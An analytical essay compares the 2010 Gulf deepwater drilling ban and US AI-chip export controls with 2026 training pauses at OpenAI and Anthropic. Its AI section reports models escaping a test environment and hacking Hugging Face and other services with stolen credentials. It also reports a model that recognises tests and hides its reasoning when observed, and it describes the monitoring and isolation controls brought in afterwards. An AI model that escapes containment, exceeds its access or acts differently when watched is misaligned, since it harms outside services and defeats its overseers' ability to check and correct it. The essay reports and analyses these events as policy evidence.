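Environmental review also took longer. Before the blowout, the regulator could often approve a deepwater plan without a separate study because it judged that such projects normally did little harm. From August 2010, every deepwater plan needed its own environmental assessment. The median time to approve an exploration plan rose from 38 days to 57, partly because companies kept leaving out information the staff now needed. GAO found that companies amended each plan 2.5 times on average, up from 0.6.

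The regulator could issue a drilling permit only after approving the plan, and its staff were unprepared for the permit reviews. A new rule required them to check drawings of each rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades meant to seal the well in an emergency. The checks were justified. During BP's blowout, workers had repeatedly activated the wrong part of the preventer because someone had connected a hose incorrectly. But the regulator's engineers had no experience with such drawings, so they printed each one, hung it on a wall and traced every line. They found real errors, and some companies took up to six months to send corrected drawings.

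The median time to get a permit for a new deepwater well rose from 20 days before the blowout to 68 days between October 2010 and May 2011, then fell to 32 days over the next four months. These figures understate the delays because GAO counted only permits that companies requested and received within the same period. There were only two such permits between October and May, and eight in the following four months. BP applied for a permit in January 2011 and received it no earlier than October, when BSEE, the agency that issued it, was created. By late 2011, companies commonly waited 200 days between filing a plan and getting a permit, according to International Business Times' *Idle Gulf Coast Drilling Rigs*.

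Between October 12 and the end of June, companies submitted 28 applications for new deepwater wells. That is about 3 a month, roughly half the rate at which the regulator had approved such wells before the blowout. International Business Times reported that some companies were applying only for wells they were certain to get approved. If companies feared another ban, they did not fear it enough to take the trouble of filing extra applications before it came.

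### What firms did with idle rigs and crews

Before the ban, 30 of the 90 rigs working in the Gulf's federal waters were in deep water, according to the Minerals Management Service's *Deepwater Horizon Rig Inspection Report* (2010). Oil companies usually lease these rigs for long periods and must keep paying when the rigs are idle. Leasing and operating a large floating rig cost about $720,000 a day, and the inter-agency report assumed that half of this was for the lease. At $360,000 a day, an idle rig would have cost about $49 million during the ban and another $50 million by the time Noble got its permit.

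Of the 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf at the time of the blowout, including those on fixed platforms, 41 were still there on September 10, although local politicians had predicted that most would leave. The rigs' owners kept most of their crews because skilled workers would be expensive to replace. Some crews did maintenance and upgrades that the owners had planned for later, as an AI developer might use a training pause to repair its data centers. The firms told officials that they could afford to keep the crews for six months but not much longer.

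Moving a rig out of the Gulf could still make sense. Devon Energy had been paying about $290,000 a day for the rig Ocean Endeavor, according to *FACTBOX-Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (2011). In July 2010 Devon paid $31 million to end the lease early, and the owner sent the rig to Egypt, World Oil (2010) reported. The fee equaled 107 days of rent, so Devon saved money if the rig would otherwise have sat idle past late October. Other companies moved rigs without giving them up. Statoil kept its lease on the drillship Discoverer Americas and sent it to Egypt too, according to Dittrick, in *Transocean moves deepwater rigs from Gulf of Mexico*.

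A rig that leaves during a short ban may stay away much longer than the ban lasts. The Ocean Endeavor's job in Egypt was to run until June 2011, eight months after drilling became legal again. Murphy Oil planned to bring another rig back from the Republic of Congo only if it was satisfied it could get permits. A senator's office listed ten rigs as having left by July 2011, and the Pelican Institute published the list in *Ten Oil Rigs Have Exited Gulf Since Obama Moratorium Went Into Effect*. The senator and the institute both opposed the government's policy, but other reports confirm several of the moves. If the list is right, about half the departures came after early September, when the ban was nearly over.

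### The forecast job losses

Early studies predicted that the ban would eliminate between 23,000 and 46,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Most assumed that nearly all of the 9,700 workers on deepwater rigs would lose their jobs. In September 2010 the inter-agency report estimated that only about 2,000 of these workers had been laid off or left the region. It estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in total, including those at suppliers and shops.

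The government's estimate for rig workers is fairly solid because officials asked the companies, but its estimate of total jobs depends on an assumption. The agencies calculated that the ban would reduce spending by $1.8 billion, which would mean 19,536 lost jobs under a standard rule of one job for every $92,136. They then assumed that a temporary ban would have only 40 to 60 percent of the usual effect. Van Ryan (2010), in *New Study*, a post for the oil industry's trade association, cited an economist's forecast of exactly 19,536 lost jobs as evidence that the government's figure was far from other estimates. But the two figures differ only by that adjustment. The blog Knowledge Problem made a similar criticism, writing that the government had reached its lower number mainly by assumption.

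Employment data offer some support for a low figure. In the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that depend most on offshore drilling, employment rose by 0.7 percent between April and July, the same as in the rest of the state. By mid-September only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits because of the ban, although self-employed workers could not claim. But BP spent more than $8 billion on the spill in the ban's first three months, about eight times as much as drilling companies cut from their spending, and some of that money created local jobs. The data therefore cannot separate the ban's effect from that of the clean-up.

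The government's estimate also covered only six months and assumed that most jobs would return when drilling resumed. The first permit came three months after that period ended. In March 2012 an association of offshore service companies told the House Natural Resources Committee that slow permitting was still hurting suppliers, the smaller firms that officials had expected to suffer most.

### Obstruction or unfinished safety work

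Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium", and they had reasons to be suspicious. When the ban ended, the regulator's director, Michael Bromwich, said the first permits would come by the end of 2010. The government published important guidance only after declaring drilling legal, and it had not trained enough staff during the ban. Banerjee (2011) reported that officials approved Noble's permit under growing pressure from courts and Congress.

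Salazar had named better containment as a purpose of the ban in July, so the containment requirement was hardly an excuse invented in October. The first permit came soon after a company met the requirement. If he had kept the ban until then, it would have lasted until February 2011, and drilling would have seemed to restart almost at once. Much of the four-month gap between the end of the ban and the first permit exists because he lifted the ban before the industry had met the containment requirement.

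The government did not ban shallow-water drilling, but from June 2010 companies drilling there had to meet many of the same new safety rules as in deep water. By June 2011 BOEMRE was approving more than 6 new shallow-water wells a month under these stricter rules, about three-quarters of the 2009 rate of 8. This suggests that the requirements specific to deep water, such as containment and environmental assessments, caused most of the extra delay in deepwater approvals, although a regulator that disliked only deepwater drilling would have produced the same pattern.

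The safety conditions explain the slow permitting after February less well. Companies had containment equipment by then, but a year later they were still getting only half as many permits as before the blowout. Inexperienced staff and incomplete applications can explain much of this shortfall without any intent to obstruct. A better prepared regulator could probably have avoided part of the delay by publishing its requirements and training its engineers while the rigs were idle.

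## Chinese purchases of AI chips before US export controls

The drilling ban stopped oil companies from using rigs they already owned or leased. Under US export controls on AI chips, Chinese companies could keep using every chip they owned but could not lawfully buy more of the restricted models without a US license. A company that expected a control therefore had a strong reason to buy beforehand. Large Chinese internet companies tried to do so in 2023 and again in 2025, and both times they ordered far more than they received. When the United States later allowed some sales again, sales recovered slowly or not at all.

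### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 the US government began to require a license to export the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips, to China, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). General rules on advanced chips followed in October, but they changed little for these two chips, so they gave Chinese firms no new deadline to beat. The H100 had barely gone on sale. In November Nvidia released the A800 for China, an A100 with slower links to other chips, and later the H800, an H100 modified in a similar way. A firm that had not stocked up could therefore still buy something close to the original.

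By August 2023 Chinese companies feared that the next rules would cover the A800 too. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with $1 billion due for delivery in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024 (Data Center Dynamics, 2023). Some of these orders were surely routine. Nvidia said that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data center equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

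The US government announced the new rules on October 17, 2023, and they covered the A800 and the H800. They were supposed to take effect 30 days later, but within about a week the government told Nvidia they applied immediately. Fortune (2023) reported that large Chinese companies had by then placed orders worth more than $5 billion for 2024.

A Chinese firm that ordered AI chips in August 2023 for delivery the next spring gained nothing by ordering early, because an export control applies when a chip ships, whatever the date of the contract. In 1966, by contrast, an American firm could keep its tax credit by signing a contract before the suspension. To receive its chips before the control took effect, the Chinese firm would have had to order them many months before anyone knew the date.

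### A longer notice period for chipmaking equipment

Makers of chipmaking equipment had more time. Japan announced its limits in March 2023 and applied them from July. The Netherlands also announced its plans in March, and its rules took effect in September. But ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, could still ship some of the affected machines under license until the end of the year.

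Chinese customs data show a rush to import chipmaking machinery in 2023. Imports rose by about 14 percent, to nearly $40 billion, although the chip industry was in a slump. In December, the last month of the Dutch licenses, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

But ASML attributed its high sales to China in 2023 to a backlog. It had delivered less than half of what Chinese customers ordered in the previous two years, and it could fill those orders when other customers postponed their deliveries. Most of the machines were also for older types of chip that the limits did not target. ASML's sales to China rose again in 2024, when they should have fallen if customers had only bought earlier to beat the deadline. The deadline probably explains the December peak, but much of the growth over the whole year probably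 had other causes.

### The rush for the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in the first half of 2024. It had about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training, but it was popular for inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing that year in case Washington restricted it too, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May 2025 if possible. One source valued these orders at more than $12 billion. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025.

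Chinese firms had suspected for months that a restriction was coming but got no formal notice. On April 9 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export license. The same day, OPB (2025) reported that the administration had backed away from restricting the chip. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that on April 14 the government told Nvidia the requirement would last indefinitely.

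Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s since late January and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter (Nvidia 2025). The table compares H20 sales in 2025 with what Nvidia had planned or thought possible.

| Nvidia's fiscal quarter | Planned or possible H20 sales | Actual H20 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Late January to late April 2025 | $7.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Late April to late July 2025 | About $8 billion | None |
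| Late July to late October 2025 | Up to $5 billion | About $50 million |

The sudden stop also left Nvidia with chips made for a market that had closed. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion but reduced the loss to $4.5 billion by reusing some materials. Customers elsewhere had little reason to buy the H20 because they could get better chips, although Nvidia (2025) sold about $650 million worth outside China in the following quarter. Nvidia warns in its annual report that a new chip may face new controls by the time it is ready for sale. A supplier that has taken such a loss has good reason to keep less stock for a market that may close again, which would make any later restart slower.

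### How much of the buying was early

The order figures exaggerate the rush. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025) compared the $16 billion in orders with Nvidia's average quarterly revenue from China and Hong Kong in the previous fiscal year, about $4.3 billion, and concluded that purchases had quadrupled. But the revenue figure counts completed sales, and Nvidia delivered less than a third of the $16 billion before the control.

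Some of the increase would have happened without the threat of export controls. Nvidia's worldwide revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was about 35 percent higher than in an average quarter of the previous fiscal year. If its sales to China had grown at the same rate, they would have reached $5.8 billion. Nvidia was on course to sell $7.1 billion of H20s, so by this measure $1.3 billion of those sales, or less than a fifth, exceeded what its overall growth would explain.

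This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The $4.3 billion baseline includes gaming chips and other products, so sales of AI chips alone grew faster than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, growth in China also had a local cause. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released cheap and capable models that many companies wanted to run. Tencent began building them into its messaging app WeChat in February. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* notes that Reuters had attributed the surge in H20 orders to this demand.

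The request for a year's supply by the end of May is better evidence of early buying, because growing demand alone would not explain such a short deadline. The buyers wanted to bring forward many months of purchases, but the license requirement interrupted deliveries about seven weeks before the deadline.

### Why H20 sales did not recover

The US government reversed its policy in mid-2025 and licensed some H20 sales in August. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune (2025). They came to about $50 million, or 1 percent of that. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

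The Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases and encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. After members of the US Congress proposed requiring security features in exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. In September China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had unfairly discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker products, although US law required it to.

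Chinese buyers also had alternatives by then. Huawei introduced a system in April 2025 that links 384 of its own chips, and after the H20 stop large Chinese data center companies sped up testing of domestic chips. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that domestic chips or cloud services could partly replace the H20 for small and medium-sized models, but that large models would be harder to run.

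Future supply was also uncertain. The United States had restricted Nvidia's products for China in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and Nvidia warned investors that licenses could be temporary and that the rules could change at any time. A company that adapts its software to a chip wants to be able to buy more of it, so a buyer that had already moved some work to Huawei's chips had little reason to move it back.

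These reasons are hard to separate for the H20, a weak chip to which all of them applied at once. What happened with a much better chip suggests that Chinese policy mattered most.

### The H200 and Chinese import limits

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, and Chinese chips could not match it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff and a limit on shipments to China of half the quantity shipped to American customers.

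Months passed with almost no deliveries. By late April 2026, Nvidia had earned no revenue from licensed H200s and did not know whether China would allow them in (Nvidia, 2026). By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

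China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. But most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, and announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

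About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Chinese companies clearly wanted more, so weak demand cannot explain the slow recovery. After the Gulf drilling ban ended, drillers had to wait for permits from only one government, but H200 buyers needed permission from two governments with different aims.

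### Renting chips abroad and ordering weaker ones

Chinese companies rented computing time on chips they did not own in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which US enforcement seemed to allow, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Renting reduced their need to stockpile chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule against large rentals of this kind and said its 2023 rules had already prohibited them.

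According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the new rule exempts chips already in transit when the government officially publishes it, if they arrive within 30 days. Existing data center arrangements have a 90-day transition period, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Because the department released the text before official publication, suppliers had a short and uncertain period to ship chips. A signed contract alone would not have qualified chips for the in-transit exemption. It is too early for trade data to show whether suppliers rushed shipments.

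Chinese companies also placed large orders for chips that remained legal. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference, at a total list price of over $35 billion. dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that deliveries will not begin until early 2027.

These orders are a poor guide to how many cards the companies will buy. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards, while Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said buyers might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. A company that wants 200,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for 2 million.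 American machine makers' order books in 1966 contained duplicate orders for similar reasons.

### How long the stockpiles lasted

Firms probably built up only a small stock of H20s just before the control. The reported rush orders imply a price of about $12,000 per chip, so $4.6 billion would have bought about 380,000 chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent normally needed about a million a year, or 200,000 over the ten weeks before the control. So at most about 180,000 chips were extra, a little more than two months' supply for these three companies. They may also have saved some chips from 2024.

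Stockpiled chips, unlike fuel, are not used up, so their owner falls behind only as its need for compute grows. In spring 2025, many large Chinese models still depended on H100s and H800s that companies had bought earlier, according to Lee. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba said that these customers were calm after H20 sales stopped and had not changed their data center plans. By late 2026, their orders for millions of weaker cards suggested a serious shortage.

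Newer chips normally reduce the value of old ones. In November 2025 Nvidia said that its Blackwell chips could run a DeepSeek model at a tenth of the H200's cost for the same output. It also said that A100s it had shipped six years earlier were still fully in use. Nvidia had an interest in promoting both its new products and the long life of its old ones, but the two statements are compatible, because an inefficient chip is still worth running if demand for compute exceeds supply.

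In China, the export controls supported the value of older chips because companies could not freely buy better ones. CNA reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. The figure comes from one person, and more expensive memory chips may explain part of the increase. By contrast, a buyer in an open market might expect a chip to lose a third of its value each year.

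A stockpile was valuable only as long as access to chips stayed restricted. A company that stockpiled H20s in early 2025 would have lost much of its advantage if China had allowed unrestricted imports of the far better H200 a year later.

### How a pause on training differs

A firm that expects export controls has reason to stockpile chips, because the controls will make chips scarcer and it can keep using the ones it has. A pause on large training runs would not by itself prevent developers from buying chips, so they would have much less reason to stockpile, especially if they expected better chips by the time training resumed. They would have more reason to start training runs before the pause began. Chinese purchases would be a better guide to how developers would respond to a pause if developers expected it to restrict chip sales too, or to exempt those that already had enough chips.

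The export controls also had no end date. A Chinese company could not plan to wait six months for the H20 to become available again, so these cases provide very little evidence about whether buyers would freeze orders during a pause with a known end. The controls applied to only some of Nvidia's customers. When Nvidia lost H20 sales worth about $8 billion in one quarter, its revenue still rose by 6 percent, because companies elsewhere were buying its other chips as fast as it could make them. A pause that covered every large developer would leave chip suppliers more dependent on demand for inference.

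## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Each company paused voluntarily, could resume at any time and knew that its rivals might carry on. A company gains nothing by rushing to beat a deadline it set itself, so neither pause can show whether developers would start runs early to get ahead of a mandated pause. The two pauses are better evidence of what developers do with their staff and chips when one kind of training stops, and OpenAI's also provides some evidence of how training restarts.

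### What OpenAI stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

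OpenAI described its response on August 18 in the statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This halt applied to inference, which reinforcement learning also depends on because the model has to attempt tasks. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

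OpenAI soon had another reason for caution. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's own safety rules. When OpenAI published its statement on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller workloads involving Astra. Other small training runs and evaluations continued, as did work on products for customers.

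OpenAI paused the stage of training in which models act, because it saw the danger there. It did not list pretraining among the activities it had stopped. A model in pretraining doesn't need to run code or go online, so it has little opportunity to break into another company's systems.

### How OpenAI restarted

OpenAI restarted in steps. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others had to wait until engineers moved them to environments better isolated from the internet and from each other. Work on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) moved first. The largest run had to wait until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved well.

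The Gulf drilling ban was also replaced by case-by-case approval, but there oil companies had to wait for a regulator. OpenAI wrote the conditions, did the work and approved the restart itself, which probably saved a lot of time. Training could take much longer to resume after a pause if an outside authority had to approve each run.

The new rules also made training more expensive. Automated detectors now check all the text that a model produces in the monitored runs and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. If inference takes 70 percent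 of the compute in a reinforcement learning run, monitoring adds 14 percent to the total. A 12-week run on the same chips would then take almost two weeks longer, which is about the length of the pause, and every long run would face a similar delay.

GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 11, at most 24 days after the statement, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The pause therefore did not delay the release for long. But Astra had been in training before the pause, so its release is weak evidence of how quickly a developer could start a large run from scratch.

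In a post on November 30, OpenAI disclosed another interruption: in September it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This may have been a separate pause, or it may have overlapped with the August hold on its largest run. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes that run as having stopped for a few weeks, so it had probably resumed by the autumn.

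On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Less than eight weeks later it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best public model on one capability index and was three points behind on another. OpenAI had therefore not fallen far behind after at least one training pause and a canceled rollout, though nobody knows whether it would otherwise have been ahead.

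It is less clear that OpenAI used the pause to answer the questions that had led to it. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers testing Astra found that it recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. The new isolation and monitoring are real changes, but they mainly limit the damage if a model misbehaves and do not show whether it will do so.

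### What Anthropic postponed

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow down to give safety work time to keep up with more capable models. In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic had raised the standard of security and alignment it required before training its next generation of models. It had therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

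Anthropic had disclosed the delay on October 26 in the prospectus for its stock market listing, shortly before the month in which the run was due to begin. It wrote that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

During the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 people, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They joined dozens of technical staff who had already switched, mostly from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

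Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to Profile's Russian news article *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Anthropic also kept using its existing models for research, which a pretraining delay doesn't prevent. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

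Anthropic also announced two restrictions on trained models. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research how to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait.

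### Why six weeks might cost only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, attributes this estimate to the group's modeling of AI progress and thinks it is slightly too low. If the estimate is about right, these capabilities would be postponed by roughly 5 percent of the delay's length.

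Lifland's reason is that other research and development continues during a pause. Suppose a pretraining run would take four months, and better methods halve the compute needed for the same result every four months. A run that begins six weeks late can use methods that are six weeks better. It needs about 21 percent less compute, so it takes 26 fewer days and finishes 16 days late instead of 42. For the delay to shrink further, to 2 or 3 days, much of the progress toward dangerous capabilities would have to come from something other than this run, such as reinforcement learning on existing models. If another developer would reach those capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic might not postpone them at all.

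The 2-to-3-day figure is compatible with Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial", because Lifland estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive, while Amodei compared the delay with the gaps between companies. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company three months ahead would lose half its lead by waiting six weeks. The date when dangerous capabilities arrive may hardly change even if Anthropic loses its place.

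The delay may have had a larger effect than the estimate implies, because the estimate accounts only for the later start of one run and leaves out the hundred or more people who stopped working on capabilities. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly wrote that the transfers and other measures made this more than a delay. If the researchers stay in their new jobs after January, the transfers could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay.

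Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the pretraining delay, although it is much shorter. If a developer kept to it throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effects add up, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. These delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

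Researchers raised a similar problem with limits on pretraining in general. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, until they can monitor models better. He acknowledged that the limit would not account for advances outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concluded that the limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. A developer can shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or the other way round. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only one of these stages, so both could shift effort to the other.

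### Did either company order fewer chips?

There is little public evidence about orders, and none of it points to an order freeze. OpenAI described its research delays in some detail in August but mentioned no change in its plans for chips or data centers. In the passages of its prospectus that Tech Trenches quotes or summarizes, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals and reduce revenue, but these warnings do not suggest that it was cutting its spending.

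A freeze would also have made little financial sense. If holding an AI chip costs 40 percent of its price per year, as guessed earlier, postponing a purchase by six weeks saves 4.6 percent of the price, and postponing it by two weeks saves 1.5 percent. A developer would save this money only if the chip would otherwise sit idle. By waiting, it could also lose its place in the supplier's queue to other customers. Chips that arrive during a short pause will also be useful long after it ends.

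Chips were unlikely to sit idle, at least at OpenAI. By September 11 customers were using Astra so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to protect capacity for existing ones. Siddiqui called this a "double-pause", with limits on compute adding to the safety concerns. If OpenAI's September pause freed any chips that could run Astra for customers, the company could have used them profitably at once, but it is not clear whether it did. The new monitoring also needed compute.

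These cases support the idea that developers would keep buying chips during a short training pause, but they are much weaker evidence that developers would do so during a long one. A company that expects to resume within weeks is unlikely to rewrite contracts for equipment that takes many months to arrive. It might rewrite them if it expected to wait two years and had more chips than its customers needed.

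### Caution or marketing

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's announcement. It points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic's products also appeared on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on November 19 in a record $81 billion offering, and Amodei's second essay followed on November 30. The blog says the company's warnings regularly fall close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

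Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the essay, and infers that investors did not regard the delay as a cost. The rise does not show what the delay cost, because the prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier and the price that morning should already have reflected it. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as the blog itself points out.

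The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay was real. A false statement in such a document can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The company may still have been going to start late anyway, for example because the new clusters weren't ready, and then described the delay as a safety measure. Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing the original schedule.

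Others thought Anthropic was doing too little. Zvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that Amodei had not explained why Anthropic could build much more powerful AI safely. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reactions to the September essay had ranged just as widely, from calling it marketing for the stock market listing to calling it nowhere near enough.

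Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. In the November essay, Amodei also conceded that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Amodei offers the delay as an example for others and also asks for a law, which partly answers the complaint that no one can check the delay.

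OpenAI also maintains that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It gave no figure. The claim is plausible, because the company was turning away subscribers and needed every advantage it could get. But OpenAI also used the claim to argue for common standards that would bind its rivals, so it had a reason to describe the disadvantage as large.

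### What rivals did

The table lists the main pauses and releases at the three companies.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI | Stops reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold |
| By September 11 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra on the market |
| September | OpenAI | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
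| September 22 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October to November 18 | Google | Releases four Gemini 4 models |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By November 19 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| November to January or later | Anthropic | Delays pretraining of its next model |

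Rivals kept releasing models during the pauses. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in the month when Anthropic should have begun its new run, and says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker reported that critics of Amodei's essay had pointed out that Google was not slowing down. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

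But these releases don't show that Google sped up because its rivals had paused. Google must have begun training the models well before it released them, probably before anyone outside Anthropic knew about the delay. Anthropic's November releases show the same lag. Like the Gulf drilling ban, a pretraining delay affects output only later, so one that starts in November would affect the models that customers get in 2027. It is too early to know whether Google or OpenAI will gain from the delay.

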